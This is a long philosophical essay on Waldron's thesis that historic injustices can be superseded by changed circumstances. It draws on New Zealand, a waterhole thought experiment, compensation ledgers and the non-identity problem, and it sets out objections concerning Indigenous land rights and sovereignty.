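Waldron said in 1992 that the possibility of supersession doesn't mean that it always happens. Whether it does, he said, depends on which circumstances are morally significant and how they have in fact changed. Christie asks in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals* who gets to decide which changes are significant. An Indigenous legal scholar in British Columbia, where treaties cover little of the land, Christie objects that writers on supersession answer this from their own traditions. Population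 growth looks obviously relevant to someone who thinks of land as a resource for people to share out, but it may look different to someone who thinks of people as having responsibilities to the land.

### New Zealand

Waldron (1992) first developed the argument for New Zealand, his home country, in *Historic Injustice*. In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. On the conventional reading, they gave up sovereignty in return for assurances that the Crown would protect their property, authority and way of life. The Crown then broke the treaty repeatedly. It bought most of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe, paying just over £14,750 for 34 million acres, about a tenth of a penny an acre, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. The Waitangi Tribunal, which the government set up in 1975 to investigate such grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably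 in buying the land. The Crown and the tribe settled the grievance only in the 1990s. Waldron mentions that his great-grandfather worked as a labourer on the sheep farms that followed the purchase, and says he is sure this background affects his views.

He accepts that all this was unjust, but denies that justice in New Zealand today could require anything like what it required in 1840. By his reckoning, the population is about twenty times larger. British colonists could once have gone home, and those in some failed colonies did, but millions of their descendants now have nowhere to go, since Britain has made it clear that it wouldn't take them. These descendants are in the position of F's children. Intermarriage has also been common, so many New Zealanders descend from both the people who lost land and the people who took it. The tribes have changed too. Reversion requires that whoever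 lost the land still exist to receive it, but many descendants of a tribe's members in 1860 now live in cities and have little connection to the tribe.

Waldron also emphasizes productivity. New technology has made hill country farmable and transformed what people can get from the land, the mines and the sea. This supports his claim that the resources are no longer the ones Māori lost, but it doesn't fit the waterhole model very well, because G has to share only when water becomes scarce. Population growth strengthens the argument from need, but productivity growth weakens it. If New Zealand can now feed twenty times as many people, and feed them better, it can more easily return some land without leaving anybody in need.

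In his lecture on treaties, Waldron took up a question he had left open, whether a treaty could protect a people's claims against changes in circumstances. International law has a doctrine called *rebus sic stantibus*, or "while things stand thus", under which a fundamental change of circumstances may release a state from a treaty. In 1870 Russia complained that the treaty that ended the Crimean War still barred its navy from the Black Sea, although other navies had since entered it. A conference in London declared that states must keep their agreements, but gave Russia most of what it wanted. John Stuart Mill wrote at the time that "no treaty is fit to be perpetual". Waldron applies the doctrine to the Treaty of Waitangi as a thought experiment and says that he isn't arguing for abandoning the treaty. He notes that even its strongest supporters expect courts to adapt its principles to modern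 conditions, which means they already agree that changed circumstances affect what the treaty requires.

### People who live side by side

Waldron's argument about the changes in New Zealand draws on an idea from Immanuel Kant. His chapter in the collection *Justice in Time* (Waldron 2004) begins with Kant's view that people may visit any part of the world to trade or make contact, but have no right to settle where others already live. Kant said less about what should happen once settlers have come anyway and had grandchildren. Waldron finds an answer in Kant's principle that people who can't avoid living next to one another have a duty to form a political society together. The grandchildren can't undo the invasion, and they shouldn't pretend it never happened, but they need common laws and a fair way of sharing what is there.

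Waldron describes the spirit of the supersession thesis as the idea that people who find themselves side by side should share the resources around them as though they were a new community, even if some of them are there because of an injustice. He allows that the past can still matter, since people may deserve things for what they have done or be entitled to things they have worked for, but he thinks justice is mainly about present people and resources.

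Waldron's phrase "as though they were a new community" goes well beyond the four-step argument, and much of what is controversial in his position comes from it. The waterhole example provides little support for it. Someone could accept that circumstances can end an injustice and still think that old claims should give way only when people would otherwise go without water. Kant's principle doesn't settle the matter, because it requires the neighbours to agree on fair terms but not to ignore how they came to be neighbours.

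### Why supersession is not automatic

None of these arguments depends on the passage of time itself. In the waterhole model, everything changes in a single dry season. Even the legal rules that give ownership to people who have openly occupied land for many years, like time limits on lawsuits, are based on things that usually accompany the passage of time. An injustice can also get worse over time. If G's numbers had doubled after the invasion while F's own waterhole kept flowing, F's 1,500 litres would have done more harm every year.

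In 2004 Waldron tested the thesis on an ongoing injustice, the building of Israeli settlements in the territories occupied since 1967. He thinks building them is undeniably unjust, and he asks whether the settlements could later become just. Most of the relevant circumstances count against this. The settlers aren't stranded as F's children are, because every settlement is within a day's walk of Israel, which would take them back. Many of them also hope to extend Israel's borders, which doesn't show a willingness to share the land on new and fair terms with the people already there.

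Waldron reaches a different conclusion about the Jewish population of Israel itself. They have nowhere else to go, so he argues that their presence either was never unjust or has long since ceased to be. This doesn't settle whether Palestinian refugees may return, because both peoples might be able to live there. Waldron leaves that question open. The answer depends partly on how much weight to give to Israel's character as a Jewish state, including the history of persecution behind it.

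Waldron also does not rule out that the settlements could one day become just. He argues that if one people drives another out of a territory and the exiles have no real prospect of returning, the population has changed and justice has to respond to the change. The thesis may therefore validate the results of successful ethnic cleansing, a conclusion he himself calls distressing. At the end of the article, he says he is far from certain that his analysis is correct.

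Waldron also considers a theory of Hume's that gives force a larger role. Hume thought that there is no justice or injustice in possession until people agree to respect what others hold. They fight until a stable pattern of possession emerges, and then see that everyone would gain by stopping. If F has seized half of G's pasture by that point, the agreement will confirm F's half. Waldron adapts this to a place where conquest has destroyed an older agreement, so that a seizure unjust under the old agreement could become just under the next. He concedes that this differs from his other arguments, since the rules at the end are not the ones that applied at the time of the seizure. If fighting decides who will own the pasture, G may also fight in the meantime, and F can't appeal to the theory for protection.

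### The original wrong

Waldron maintains that the original act remains wrong even after circumstances change. The drought makes F's presence at the waterhole just, but it doesn't justify the invasion. While an injustice is under way, the duty is to stop it, and if that fails, to reverse it at once. Waldron says that the chance that it will be superseded decades later is not even "the scintilla of a reason" for leaving it alone. This begins his answer to the worry that his thesis encourages wrongdoers to hold on to what they took.

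Waldron thinks that descendants of people who suffered historic injustices can properly demand acknowledgement and apology, and that at least symbolic compensation may be due to them. So after the drought, F should still admit what it did, even while it continues to use the water. F also took about 2.7 million litres of water that belonged to G in the five years before the drought. Waldron treats whether G can claim anything for that water as a separate question from whether F may stay.

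## What is still owed once an injustice has been superseded?

The drought gives F a right to drink at G's waterhole, but F still has not compensated G for the water it took in the five years before the drought. If the drought ends, the two groups will also have to decide whether F can stay.

### When a new waterhole appears

The political theorists Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore think the word "supersession" in Waldron's thesis leads people to assume that the victims have no claims left. So they distinguish *full* supersession, which leaves no claim standing, from *partial* supersession, in which some claims lapse and others survive. They also distinguish *final* supersession, which is permanent, from *dormant* supersession, which only suspends a claim until circumstances change again.

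If supersession is full, F and G might split the waterhole's 3,000 litres a day equally, as though they had arrived together. If it is partial, the history still affects how the water is divided. F might get only the 1,000 litres it needs, because the waterhole was G's and F forced its way in.

Suppose that ten years into the drought a spring opens half a day's walk away, with enough water for all of F. If supersession was dormant, F must move to the spring and G gets its waterhole back. If it was final, F may stay, even though it no longer needs G's water. Meyer and Waligore think supersession could become final if everyone grew attached to the waterhole over generations, so that expelling people would be wrong. So it may matter whether the spring opens after ten years or after a hundred. The size of F's share is separate from how long F keeps it, since F could have an equal share for now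 and have to leave later, or have a smaller share permanently.

When Waldron said that G must share at least until F can practicably move elsewhere, he was in effect describing dormant supersession. A right to share that could end at that point gives F little security. F's members would be unwise to plant an orchard that they might have to abandon after one wet winter, and they have a reason not to search very hard for other water.

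In a 2022 reply to his critics, Waldron agreed that supersession is a matter of degree and that his waterhole example lies at one end of the range. But he resisted the idea that there must always be a "discount" on the rights F acquires, whether because the invasion was wrong or because G owned the waterhole first. The philosopher Julio Montero, for instance, thinks that need may entitle F to use G's water without making F an owner. For Waldron, if supersession is full, F has as good a right to its 1,500 litres as G has to the rest.

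### A ledger for F and G

Waldron can refuse the discount because he treats compensation separately from restitution, a distinction he first drew in the same reply. Changed circumstances can end G's claim to restitution, but not its claim to compensation for the wrong. He says F owes damages for the original act and, if it doesn't pay them, something more for the delay, much as a borrower owes interest. Because F repeats the injustice for as long as it wrongfully stays, it also owes something for each further period.

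To see how these debts add up, suppose the invasion itself did £10,000 of damage, the water F took was worth £2,000 a year, and unpaid debts accrue simple interest at 5 per cent. F pays nothing, and the drought begins after five years.

| | When the drought begins | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for the invasion | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Five years of wrongful possession | £10,000 | £10,000 |
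| Interest on what F hasn't paid | £3,500 | £8,500 |
| Total | £23,500 | £28,500 |

The drought affects only the charge for possession. F's drinking is no longer wrong, so F incurs no new charges for it, but its existing debt remains and accrues £1,000 of interest a year. By the tenth year, supersession has reduced what F owes by £11,000 from the £39,500 it would have owed without the drought, but F still owes more than it did when the drought began.

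A discount might have cost F less. If G cancelled the debt and instead kept 500 of F's 1,500 litres a day, F would lose about £667 worth of water a year at the ledger's prices, which is less than the interest. But water would cost more in a drought, and a discount could last as long as the sharing does, whereas F can eventually pay off a debt.

The ledger leaves out what G might have gained by using the water, such as crops from an irrigated garden. Waldron doesn't discuss such losses in his reply, perhaps because he doubts there is any fact about what people would have chosen.

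Meyer and Waligore have since argued that this model generates many more claims from the past than Waldron realises. He had long described the spirit of his thesis as a concern with present people and resources. Someone with that attitude will find it hard to explain why F should hand over £28,500 during a drought for things it did years ago. They think the model makes most sense as a form of partial supersession, in which the claim to the waterhole lapses but the claim to compensation survives. But that gives the past more weight than Waldron has seemed willing to give it. They think the thesis doesn't require his attitude, because one can accept that circumstances sometimes end an old claim and still think that justice is mostly about history.

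Their criticism becomes more serious as a debt gets older. At 3 per cent compound interest, £10,000 grows to more than £1.1 million in 160 years. If F's descendants own little besides the land they live on, they could pay only by giving up that land, which supersession was supposed to let them keep. Waldron could limit the debt to what they can afford. But then present needs would restrict compensation as well as restitution, and he would have to say either that changed circumstances can end both or that the unaffordable part of the debt is dormant.

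### A fair share of what was taken

A. John Simmons, a Lockean philosopher, agrees with Waldron that circumstances affect what people may own, but he doesn't conclude that circumstances can end a victim's claim. In *Historical Rights and Fair Shares* (2012, first published in 1995), Simmons defends historical theories of property in what he calls a very limited way, partly because they capture what most people already think about ownership.

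On Simmons's account, people come to own things by making them part of their legitimate plans and activities, but only up to a fair share. Two castaways may divide an island between them. If two more wash ashore, the first two have to give up some land so that the newcomers can make a living. David Lyons thought the first two might have to give up private property altogether. Simmons thinks they usually only have to "downsize" to a smaller holding of their own.

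The same reasoning applies to stolen land. Suppose settlers took 50,000 hectares from a people who now number 1,000, and the country's population has since grown until a fair share is 20 hectares per person. Their claim has shrunk to 20,000 hectares. On Lyons's view, it would by now be a claim to a fair share of the country's resources in general, which the government might meet with schools or money. On Simmons's view, it is still a claim to 20,000 hectares of the land the settlers took.

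How much the victims keep depends on what makes a share fair. Miller points out in *Lockeans versus Nationalists on Territorial Rights* that a fair share could mean an equal share or just enough for a decent life. At the waterhole, equality gives each group 1,500 litres, while sufficiency might leave G with 2,000. Miller thinks the equal share is closer to Locke and finds the sufficiency reading hard to defend. If one of two islanders takes nearly all the good land and leaves the other barely enough, getting there first doesn't justify what he took.

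Simmons also rejects Waldron's argument that a claim to a thing fades when the thing no longer plays a part in its owner's life. In *Boundaries of Authority*, he argues that whoever first works on a thing marks it as their own, and that it stays theirs until they deliberately abandon it. Miller compares this to the convention that a towel left on a sun lounger in the morning reserves it for the day. If people acquire things by using them productively, why shouldn't Jane eventually acquire something that has become central to her projects and peripheral to Peter's? Simmons himself wrote in 1992 that unused things return to the common stock.

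This objection is stronger against an idle landowner than against the victim of a theft. G stopped using half of its water because armed men blocked its access. A Lockean could say that disuse ends ownership only when the owner chose it, and it would be strange if a thief could end his victim's title by forcing the disuse.

Population growth is a greater difficulty for Simmons's theory. Miller objects that if fair shares depend on population size, a state could let its population grow and then demand land from its neighbours. The problem is worse after a conquest, because the newcomers whose needs reduce the victims' share may be there only because of it. Settlers could then reduce what they owed by bringing in more settlers. To prevent this, the theory would need a rule about whose arrival counts, and it would be hard to apply to the newcomers' children, who didn't choose where to be born.

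### Reparation without restitution

A year before Waldron's reply, Harrison argued that supersession threatens restitution but not reparation. On this reading, Waldron's 1992 article conflates the two. Waldron uses the word "reparation" almost throughout, but his examples are about whether people must give things back.

Harrison tests this on the stranded space explorers, whose supplies barely keep both groups alive. The wrongdoers can't return anything without dying, but they can still apologise publicly, reserve government posts for the other group, or run programmes to ensure its members get their share of what is available. They can also promise to transfer resources once they have some to spare. In New Zealand, taxpayers without Māori ancestry could fund special assistance, and the government could help Māori groups buy land within their former holdings as it comes up for sale, neither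 of which would force anyone to leave home.

Some of these measures take time, and Harrison worries about treating full reparation as a single package. Suppose it requires an apology, new public bodies and a large transfer of land, and that the public won't accept the transfer until years of education have changed its attitudes. If the whole package lapses because the land can't change hands today, the government has an excuse never to start. Treating the parts separately lets the government begin with the apology and plan for the land transfer. But Harrison admits that nobody can tell at the outset whether a government is delaying the transfer in good faith.

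Harrison concludes that the supersession thesis implies nothing about reparation. That seems too strong. In the harshest case, present need blocks every payment, and little more than the apology may still be owed. The victims may still have a valid claim to the rest of the reparation, but they can't collect it while the hardship lasts.

Harrison, following Locke, also limits reparation to people whom a wrongful act has injured. Suppose that much later every waterhole in the region has shrunk, and everyone would be living at bare subsistence even if F had never invaded. Harrison accepts that members of G born into that world have no claim to reparation, although any surviving victims still would. By the same reasoning, the farmers' grandchildren have no claim to reparation if the seizure has left them no poorer.

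### People who would not have been born

Lambrecht accepts that reparation can still be owed when restitution no longer is, but thinks it is a mistake to base reparation on injury. One reason is the *non-identity problem*, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Suppose Rosa was ten when the soldiers drove her out of the valley. She grew up in a resettlement town, met her husband there, and had a daughter, Nadia, twenty years after the seizure. Nadia, now thirty, believes the seizure harmed her because she grew up in a cramped flat when she could have grown up on a farm.

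But every person develops from a particular egg and a particular sperm. Even if Rosa had married the same man and conceived a month later, she would have had a different child. Without the seizure she would have stayed in the valley and probably never met him. Nadia's complaint therefore runs into this argument:

1. A person has a claim to redress for a wrong only if the wrong injured her.
2. An event injures a person only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.
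3. Without the seizure, Nadia would never have existed.
4. If her life is worth living, the seizure didn't leave her worse off, so she has no claim to redress for it.

The argument doesn't affect Rosa's claim, since she was alive when the soldiers came. But Lambrecht thinks it applies to everyone alive today when an injustice is as large as the slave trade, which changed who met whom and when across much of the world.

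The second step depends on what an injury is, so Nadia's claim might succeed under a different definition. Lambrecht tries several. Comparing Nadia's condition after the seizure with her condition before it doesn't help, because she didn't exist before it. Elizabeth Harman proposes that an event harms people if it puts them in a bad state, such as pain or early death, even when it also benefits them. But stealing a bicycle from someone who is away on holiday doesn't put the owner in such a state, and the thief surely owes redress. If bad states include any setback to a person's interests, then someone who tramples a prize lawn to save its drowning owner owes redress for the grass, which seems implausible.

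Lukas Meyer has suggested that an act injures people if it leaves them below the level needed for a minimally good life. Lambrecht replies that many descendants of Jews who fled pogroms for North America live well above any such level, so this definition would rule out their claims. It would also rule out Nadia's claim, now that she has a good income.

Lambrecht's other reason for giving up injury is the *causal problem*, which would remain even if the same people were going to be born anyway. Many things happen between an old wrong and a present hardship. Nadia's childhood home may have been cramped because of the seizure, but if the farms would have failed in a later slump, her family might have ended up in the same sort of flat. It is then hard to say that the seizure made the difference. Requiring only that the wrong contributed to the hardship would make wrongdoers liable for too much.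 In one of Lambrecht's examples, a driver blocks a woman's driveway by parking across it, so she has to take a bus, which terrorists attack. The driver wronged her and contributed to her injuries, but doesn't seem to owe her anything for the attack.

Lambrecht avoids both problems by dropping the first step of the argument. A person has a claim to redress if someone has wronged her, whether or not the wrong harmed her. A man who sleeps in an absent owner's bed owes the owner something even if he does no damage. The claim doesn't depend on comparing the claimant's life with how it would have gone without the wrong, so it doesn't matter whether she would have existed without it, or what else might have made her poor.

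Lambrecht still has to explain how an act can wrong people who aren't yet born, and borrows two possible answers without endorsing the details of either. Rahul Kumar argues that American slavery gave Black people an inferior status as a group, and so wronged every member, including those born later. Sanderson argues that Canada wronged Indigenous peoples by subordinating their political institutions, and that it continues to do so.

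Lambrecht argues that a right leaves the decision to the person who holds it, and that guessing what she would decide is not the same as her deciding. A critic might object that anyone who owes her life to a wrong would gladly waive the right it violated, and that surgeons already operate on unconscious patients on the assumption that they would consent. But the wrongs in question were terrible for other people, and Nadia may be glad to be alive and still refuse to consent to soldiers driving forty thousand people from their homes.

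### Who holds the claim, and for how much

Lambrecht says that neither model of redress settles how much anyone should pay, and aims only to show that present people can have claims. In the valley, it is uncertain whether they do. Kumar's argument works for slavery because the law ranked people. But the government may have had no opinion of the farmers and might have cleared anybody who lived beside that river. If so, it wronged forty thousand people without expressing anything about their descendants. Sanderson's argument applies to Nadia if the state still denies her people a right to govern themselves. But that would be a present injustice, and Waldron has never denied that present injustices should stop. If Nadia's people have had full political rights since before she was born, the wrong-based model doesn't yet explain how the seizure wronged her.

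It is also hard to determine how much is owed. Lambrecht holds that wrongdoers owe money when it is needed to restore the situation that ought to have existed. That can work for equal status, since we can describe a society of equals without knowing who would have been born into it, but it works badly for land. If the farmers had stayed in the valley, as they ought to have, Nadia would not have been born. No sum could put her in the position she would have been in, so the non-identity problem returns when we try to set an amount.

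One response is to treat the people of the valley as a group that has existed throughout. *Compensation for Historic Injustice* (Miller 2022) argues that if a state wrongs a group and never remedies the wrong, people can claim compensation as members of a deprived group, even though the group would have had different members without the wrong. This requires the group to have survived, which is doubtful if the farmers' descendants are scattered across a dozen cities. Miller also accepts that the ultimate purpose of paying a group is to benefit individuals. David Heyd, in the collection that Truccone introduces, argues that appealing to groups doesn't avoid the problem.

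Another response is based on what the state failed to do after Nadia was born. When she was one, it still owed her mother compensation. If it had paid then, the same child would have grown up in a better-off household, so the failure to pay did injure her. Bernard Boxill and George Sher, among others, have defended claims of this kind. These claims fit with Waldron's ledger, in which every year of non-payment adds to the debt.

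But it isn't obvious that the state wronged Nadia by not paying Rosa. If Ben never pays Ann for her bicycle, Ann's daughter may get fewer presents, yet Ben's debt is to Ann. Andrew Cohen answers by appealing to parents' duties to their children. By keeping Rosa's money, the state also makes it harder for her to provide what she owes Nadia. Even so, Nadia could claim only what her mother would have spent on her, which might be much less than the value of the farm.

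A simpler possibility is that Nadia will inherit Rosa's claim, as she might inherit a bank account. She can inherit her mother's savings without anyone having to show that she would have been better off if the bank had never existed. Janna Thompson has defended redress on this basis. Harrison notes that Waldron's theory of property ties ownership to the plans of living people, which counts against inheriting a claim to a particular farm. But Harrison replies that a claim to reparation need not be tied to any particular property. Inheritance also identifies who holds the claim and how much they are owed, which Lambrecht's model doesn't. However, the money may go to the wrong people. A farmer with no children might have left everything to a cousin abroad and nothing to the relatives who shared his exile.

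The sum may also depend on what the victims did after the wrong. The usual calculation takes what they would have had without it and subtracts what they have now. Miller would instead subtract what they would have now if they had responded to the wrong with reasonable prudence. Suppose a family would have had £500,000 without the seizure, now has £200,000, and would have had £300,000 if it hadn't wasted some of its remaining money. The usual method gives £300,000 and Miller's gives £200,000. If the family instead worked unusually hard and now has £400,000, the usual method gives only £100,000, while Miller's still gives £200,000. This seems fairer, because the family doesn't lose compensation for its extra effort. Miller adds that the standard of prudence has to suit the victims' own culture and circumstances, since the wrong may have damaged their ability to respond.

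Some of the farmers will have died in exile without heirs, and no payment can reach them. It would be odd if the state owed nothing on their account because they left nobody behind. Meyer (2004), in *Surviving Duties and Symbolic Compensation*, argues that benefits to people alive now or in the future are only part of the justification for redress. If so, the living may have a reason to build a memorial or hold a ceremony even when there is nobody left to compensate.

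It isn't clear how the symbolic compensation Waldron accepts relates to the damages in his later ledger. Spending £10,000 on a monument doesn't settle a debt of £10,000 to the dead. Miller suggests that when people want recognition, a payment has to be large enough to be significant, but its exact size may not matter so much. A grandchild who complains that nobody has admitted what happened in the valley might accept a modest sum with an admission but refuse a much larger sum without one.

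## Do critics show that some injustices cannot be superseded?

Harrison and Lambrecht accept that a claim to land may lapse, and ask what else is owed. Other critics don't accept that such claims may lapse. Most of them write about Indigenous peoples, because Waldron hinted that their claims had already been superseded. He said nobody could be sure the changes since colonisation had ended the injustice, but that "it would not be surprising if they did".

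### How much of a title lapses

In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton (2005) accepts Waldron's argument but thinks it shows only that a distribution that began unjustly may become just in certain limited circumstances. Patton doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets those conditions, and concludes that the argument undermines Indigenous rights less than people commonly suppose.

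The waterhole case shows why someone might doubt this. G had to share because F would otherwise have died of thirst. But a cattle station in the Australian outback can cover thousands of square kilometres and employ a few dozen people, and returning it wouldn't leave anyone in Sydney short of food or shelter. Waldron wrote in 2002 that if a small Indigenous group had exclusive rights over a large territory today, many people would go hungry. Reibold (2019), in *Why indigenous land rights have not been superseded*, points out that this is a factual claim and assumes the new owners would stop farming or refuse to sell to anyone else. They might keep farming, or lease the land to the people who farm it now.

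Reibold also thinks that Waldron treats ownership too much as a single thing. Ownership is a package of rights to use the land, control it (by selling it, giving it away or setting terms for others), benefit from its income and value, and have access to it. Waldron himself analysed private property this way in the 1980s. The law often divides these rights, as when a tenant lives in a flat and a landlord collects the rent. So Reibold asks of each right whether returning it would push anyone below a decent minimum, or wreck the plans of someone whose life depends on the land. If it would, that right has lapsed, but the others go back to the original owners.

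| Kind of land | What the present holders keep | What goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Undeveloped land | nothing | everything |
| Rented homes | the tenants stay in their homes | the rent, at a level the tenants can afford |
| Family farms | the use of the land while the family farms it | a share of the profits and some say over development |
| Land owned by a large company with many shareholders | perhaps payment for improvements | everything |

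Suppose a property company owns 200 flats on stolen land and collects £2 million a year in rent. Evicting the tenants would be wrong, so the original people can't use the flats. But the tenants already pay rent, and it makes little difference to them who receives it. If the company's shareholders hold it among dozens of other investments, none of them will lose a home or a livelihood. On Reibold's test, the £2 million should then go to the original people. But a retired couple who own and live in a house on the same land pay no rent now, and if they can't afford to start, the right to charge them has lapsed.

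This approach removes much of the apparent conflict between old claims and present needs, because people mostly need to keep living and working where they are. Reibold's version of supersession is also reversible. If the farmer's children want to sell to a developer, the family's attachment has ended and the whole title goes back.

How many rights lapse still depends on what justice requires today. If it requires only that everyone's basic needs are met, few do. If it requires equal shares of resources, most Indigenous peoples would keep only a fair share of what they once had. But Waldron's 1992 argument applies only where people are honestly trying to arrange things justly for the future. Reibold observes that hardly any government is trying to equalise wealth. None is breaking up the estates of its richest citizens, so none can invoke equality only when an Indigenous people asks for its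 land. Waldron therefore has to choose between a low standard, which many welfare states meet but which extinguishes few claims, and a high one, which would extinguish many claims but which hardly any state is trying to meet.

Waldron might adopt a standard in between, such as Rawls's concern for the worst-off. Reibold answers that taxing the rich would help the worst-off far more than keeping land from peoples who are rarely wealthy. Waldron's condition also fits oddly with his own example, since F's children need water whether or not anybody is trying to arrange things justly. The condition seems to matter only for claims beyond bare need, which are the claims Reibold and Waldron disagree about.

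Julio Montero, a former chair of Amnesty International in Argentina, defends the low standard on principle. Kant held that people who occupy land before they share a legal order with their neighbours have a provisional right to it, which the legal order must later settle. Montero argues that Argentina should respect the provisional rights its Indigenous peoples held before colonisation, provided that everyone in the territory receives minimal justice, which includes having their basic needs met. Waldron also starts from Kant, but Montero thinks neighbours should begin with what each of them already held rather than share the land as though they were a new community.

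Both views have the same implication in the waterhole case. An egalitarian might prefer Waldron's view because it seems unfair for one group to be much richer than another because its ancestors arrived earlier. But this unfairness would be a reason to limit all inherited wealth, including that of the settlers' descendants.

### Has the injustice stopped?

Sanderson argues in *Against Supersession* that Waldron misdescribes his main example, the wrongs against Indigenous people, as merely historic when governments are still committing them. Sanderson agrees that circumstances have changed, but takes this to mean that justice will now involve hard choices and probably sacrifice. Murdock argues that settler colonialism is continuous, and that Waldron's contrast between a past wrong and present circumstances makes Indigenous nations seem to belong to a past that can't be recovered. Murdock draws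 on settler colonial theory, the study of colonies where the newcomers came to stay. Patrick Wolfe, a historian in that field, has described invasion as "a structure not an event". One of Murdock's examples is American policing, which began with slave patrols. In the special issue of *Res Publica* that Truccone introduced in 2024, Macarena Marey and Alejandro de Oto also argue for treating historic injustices as contemporary ones.

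The strength of this objection depends on what the critics think is continuing. If they mean only that the settlers' descendants still have the land, they are assuming what they need to prove. F is still at the waterhole too, and Waldron argues that staying can be just when arriving was not. The objection is much stronger if the state is still doing things that would be wrong regardless of the past, such as breaking treaties that it recognises or policing one people as a threat to the others.

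Waldron replies that continuing injustice is relevant to whether supersession has occurred, but doesn't show that supersession can't occur. He agrees with Murdock that settler injustice may have left the present regime unable to function adequately. His reply is logically correct, just as proving that a patient is still ill doesn't prove that the illness is incurable. But the countries in dispute include the ones he wrote the thesis about, and if the injustice continues there, he should withdraw his remark that supersession wouldn't be surprising.

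Waldron's critics also need to show how present mistreatment bears on who should own the land. Suppose F bullies G at the waterhole and cheats it of its share. F must stop, but F's children still need to drink. Similarly, evidence that the police mistreat Indigenous people is a reason to change the police, but it doesn't yet show who should own a particular forest. Waldron's condition about honest effort helps connect mistreatment to ownership, because a government that still mistreats a people can hardly ask them to give up their old claims for the sake of a just future together.

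The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev prefers the term "enduring injustice", for injustice that has roots in the past but matters because it persists and seems likely to continue. Part of the appeal is practical, because citizens care less about past wrongs than present ones, and may do more about a wrong if they see that it hasn't ended. Waldron has doubted whether fishing rights should return to a Māori tribe that once fed its members from the sea, now that many of them live in cities and the welfare state supports those in need. He suspects that the tribe is the same body only in name. Spinner-Halev replies that Indigenous peoples may see no such change in the state, and may still regard it as the government that broke the treaties, whatever reforms it has made since.

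If endurance is what matters, though, the history might not matter much. Catherine Lu, who writes about unjust social structures, accepts that old injustices need no special redress once they have stopped causing disadvantage, except perhaps to reduce distrust. That is close to Waldron's view that people should be able to describe any present deprivation without mentioning 1860. Seunghyun Song tries to show that the history still matters, using the example of languages. A child whose grandparents lost their language because their school beat them for speaking it may speak perfect English and lack nothing practical. Song argues that dignity can still give people a claim to revive a lost language, and that this claim depends partly on how they lost it.

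### Who decides which changes count?

Christie objects to the terms of the debate, using British Columbia as an example. For more than a century, Canadian law recognised only weak Indigenous interests in land. In 1997 the Supreme Court held in *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* that Indigenous peoples could hold a substantial title to land they had occupied exclusively when the Crown asserted sovereignty. The court treated this title as having existed since that time, so in law the owners had never lost their land, although the Crown had kept them off it.

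A defender of supersession could reply that a title may weaken over generations of exclusion. Christie refuses to join that argument because both sides rely on Canadian ideas of property. A people may understand its relation to a valley as a set of responsibilities, but courts will protect that relation only if the people presents it as a property right. Even then, Canadian governments can infringe the right if they can justify doing so. In 2019, more than twenty years after *Delgamuukw*, Christie could find only one piece of land in Canada that a people held under Aboriginal title. Christie suspects that Indigenous law is what is really being superseded, and that academics are helping, knowingly or not. On this view, people should talk of supersession only when everyone involved shares an understanding of law and justice.

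Sanderson's work shows how far these understandings can differ. Many Indigenous people describe themselves as stewards, who owe duties to the land and are owed duties by it. Sanderson insists that a steward is still an owner, with the same claim to the land's return as a farmer who had fenced it. Ideas about time differ too. Quebec City celebrated its 400th anniversary in 2008, but Indigenous cultures had been there for several thousand years when it was founded, so two centuries of settlement needn't seem long. The Iroquois maintained their alliances through repeated ceremonies, gifts and talks, and a promise of peace did not expire. A people with that practice might treat a great change in circumstances as a reason to renew an agreement, whereas Waldron thinks it could be a reason to release someone from it.

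Waldron has conceded that his account is thin here and that Indigenous understandings of land should complement it. This probably wouldn't satisfy Christie, since Waldron would still be deciding where those understandings fit.

Disagreement doesn't show that the supersession thesis is false. People also disagree about whether stolen land must always go back, and Christie's own argument ends with a value that many would dispute, the continued existence of diverse living systems. Christie's point is more persuasive as an objection to letting one party apply the thesis. The neighbour's grandson shouldn't judge whether circumstances have changed enough for him to keep Ellen's farm. A government that decides the same question about land it took is judging its own case by its own standards. A tribunal that both peoples accepted might avoid this problem, though they would first have to agree on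 how it should reason.

The political theorist Burke Hendrix thinks that the thesis is correct in the abstract but objects to its selective use. Waldron treats Indigenous land claims as an application of Nozick's theory. Hendrix replies that they look Nozickean only because of the societies where Indigenous peoples have to make them. Countries such as Canada and the United States rarely take property without the owner's consent, pay little attention to how needs have changed since the owner acquired it, and tolerate great inequality. For example, a timber company doesn't have to prove every generation that it still needs its forest. When Waldron asked in 2003 why champions of Indigenous rights were borrowing principles from Locke and Grotius, he was asking about principles that, on Hendrix's account, everyone around them uses too.

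Hendrix concludes that Indigenous peoples may rely on these principles for as long as everyone else does, even if neither they nor their supporters think them ideal. Egalitarians should generally take their side, since the inequality will exist anyway and the only open question is who benefits. Waldron has accepted that law and politics often leave Indigenous claimants little choice. Hendrix's argument is about fair treatment, so it would lose its force in a country that reviewed everyone's holdings in light of present needs. But it is a problem for existing countries, which protect the timber company's title as if only history mattered. By that standard, the company might have no title.

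### Can a people lose the right to govern itself?

A people driven from its land has usually also lost the power to make law there. In 2008, Cara Nine considered how the supersession thesis applies to such territorial rights, which differ from property rights. A Canadian can own a house in France without any say over the French laws that apply to it. So even if settlers' descendants need somewhere to live, it doesn't follow that their government is entitled to rule the people whose land they live on.

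Waldron therefore made a separate argument about sovereignty in a 2006 lecture. Suppose a colonial regime unjustly took over the government of an Indigenous people in the nineteenth century. People now expect a modern state to do many things that no government did then. Even if the old institutions governed well by the standards of their day, they may be unable to do these things. Waldron resists returning sovereignty to institutions in that position. He would also define the people who hold sovereignty as everyone in the territory, rather than one ethnic group within it.

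In his argument about land, Waldron kept the principles of justice fixed and let the facts change, but here he lets the standards change too. His precedent is the "capitulations", under which the Ottoman Empire granted Europeans privileges such as exemption from certain taxes. Critics later attacked these as unequal and inconsistent with modern ideas of sovereignty. But the capitulations gave privileges to foreigners from increasingly powerful states, whereas a treaty is often an Indigenous people's main protection against a stronger neighbour.

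Meyer and Waligore raise a more serious problem. The colonisers' governments could already do many things that Indigenous governments couldn't, and Waldron denies that this entitled them to take over. But if this difference was no reason to seize power, why is it a reason to keep power that was seized? Waldron could answer that people have since come to depend on the state. Nobody in New Zealand relied on the colonial government for a pension in 1840, but millions of people now rely on public services and would be harmed if those services suddenly stopped.

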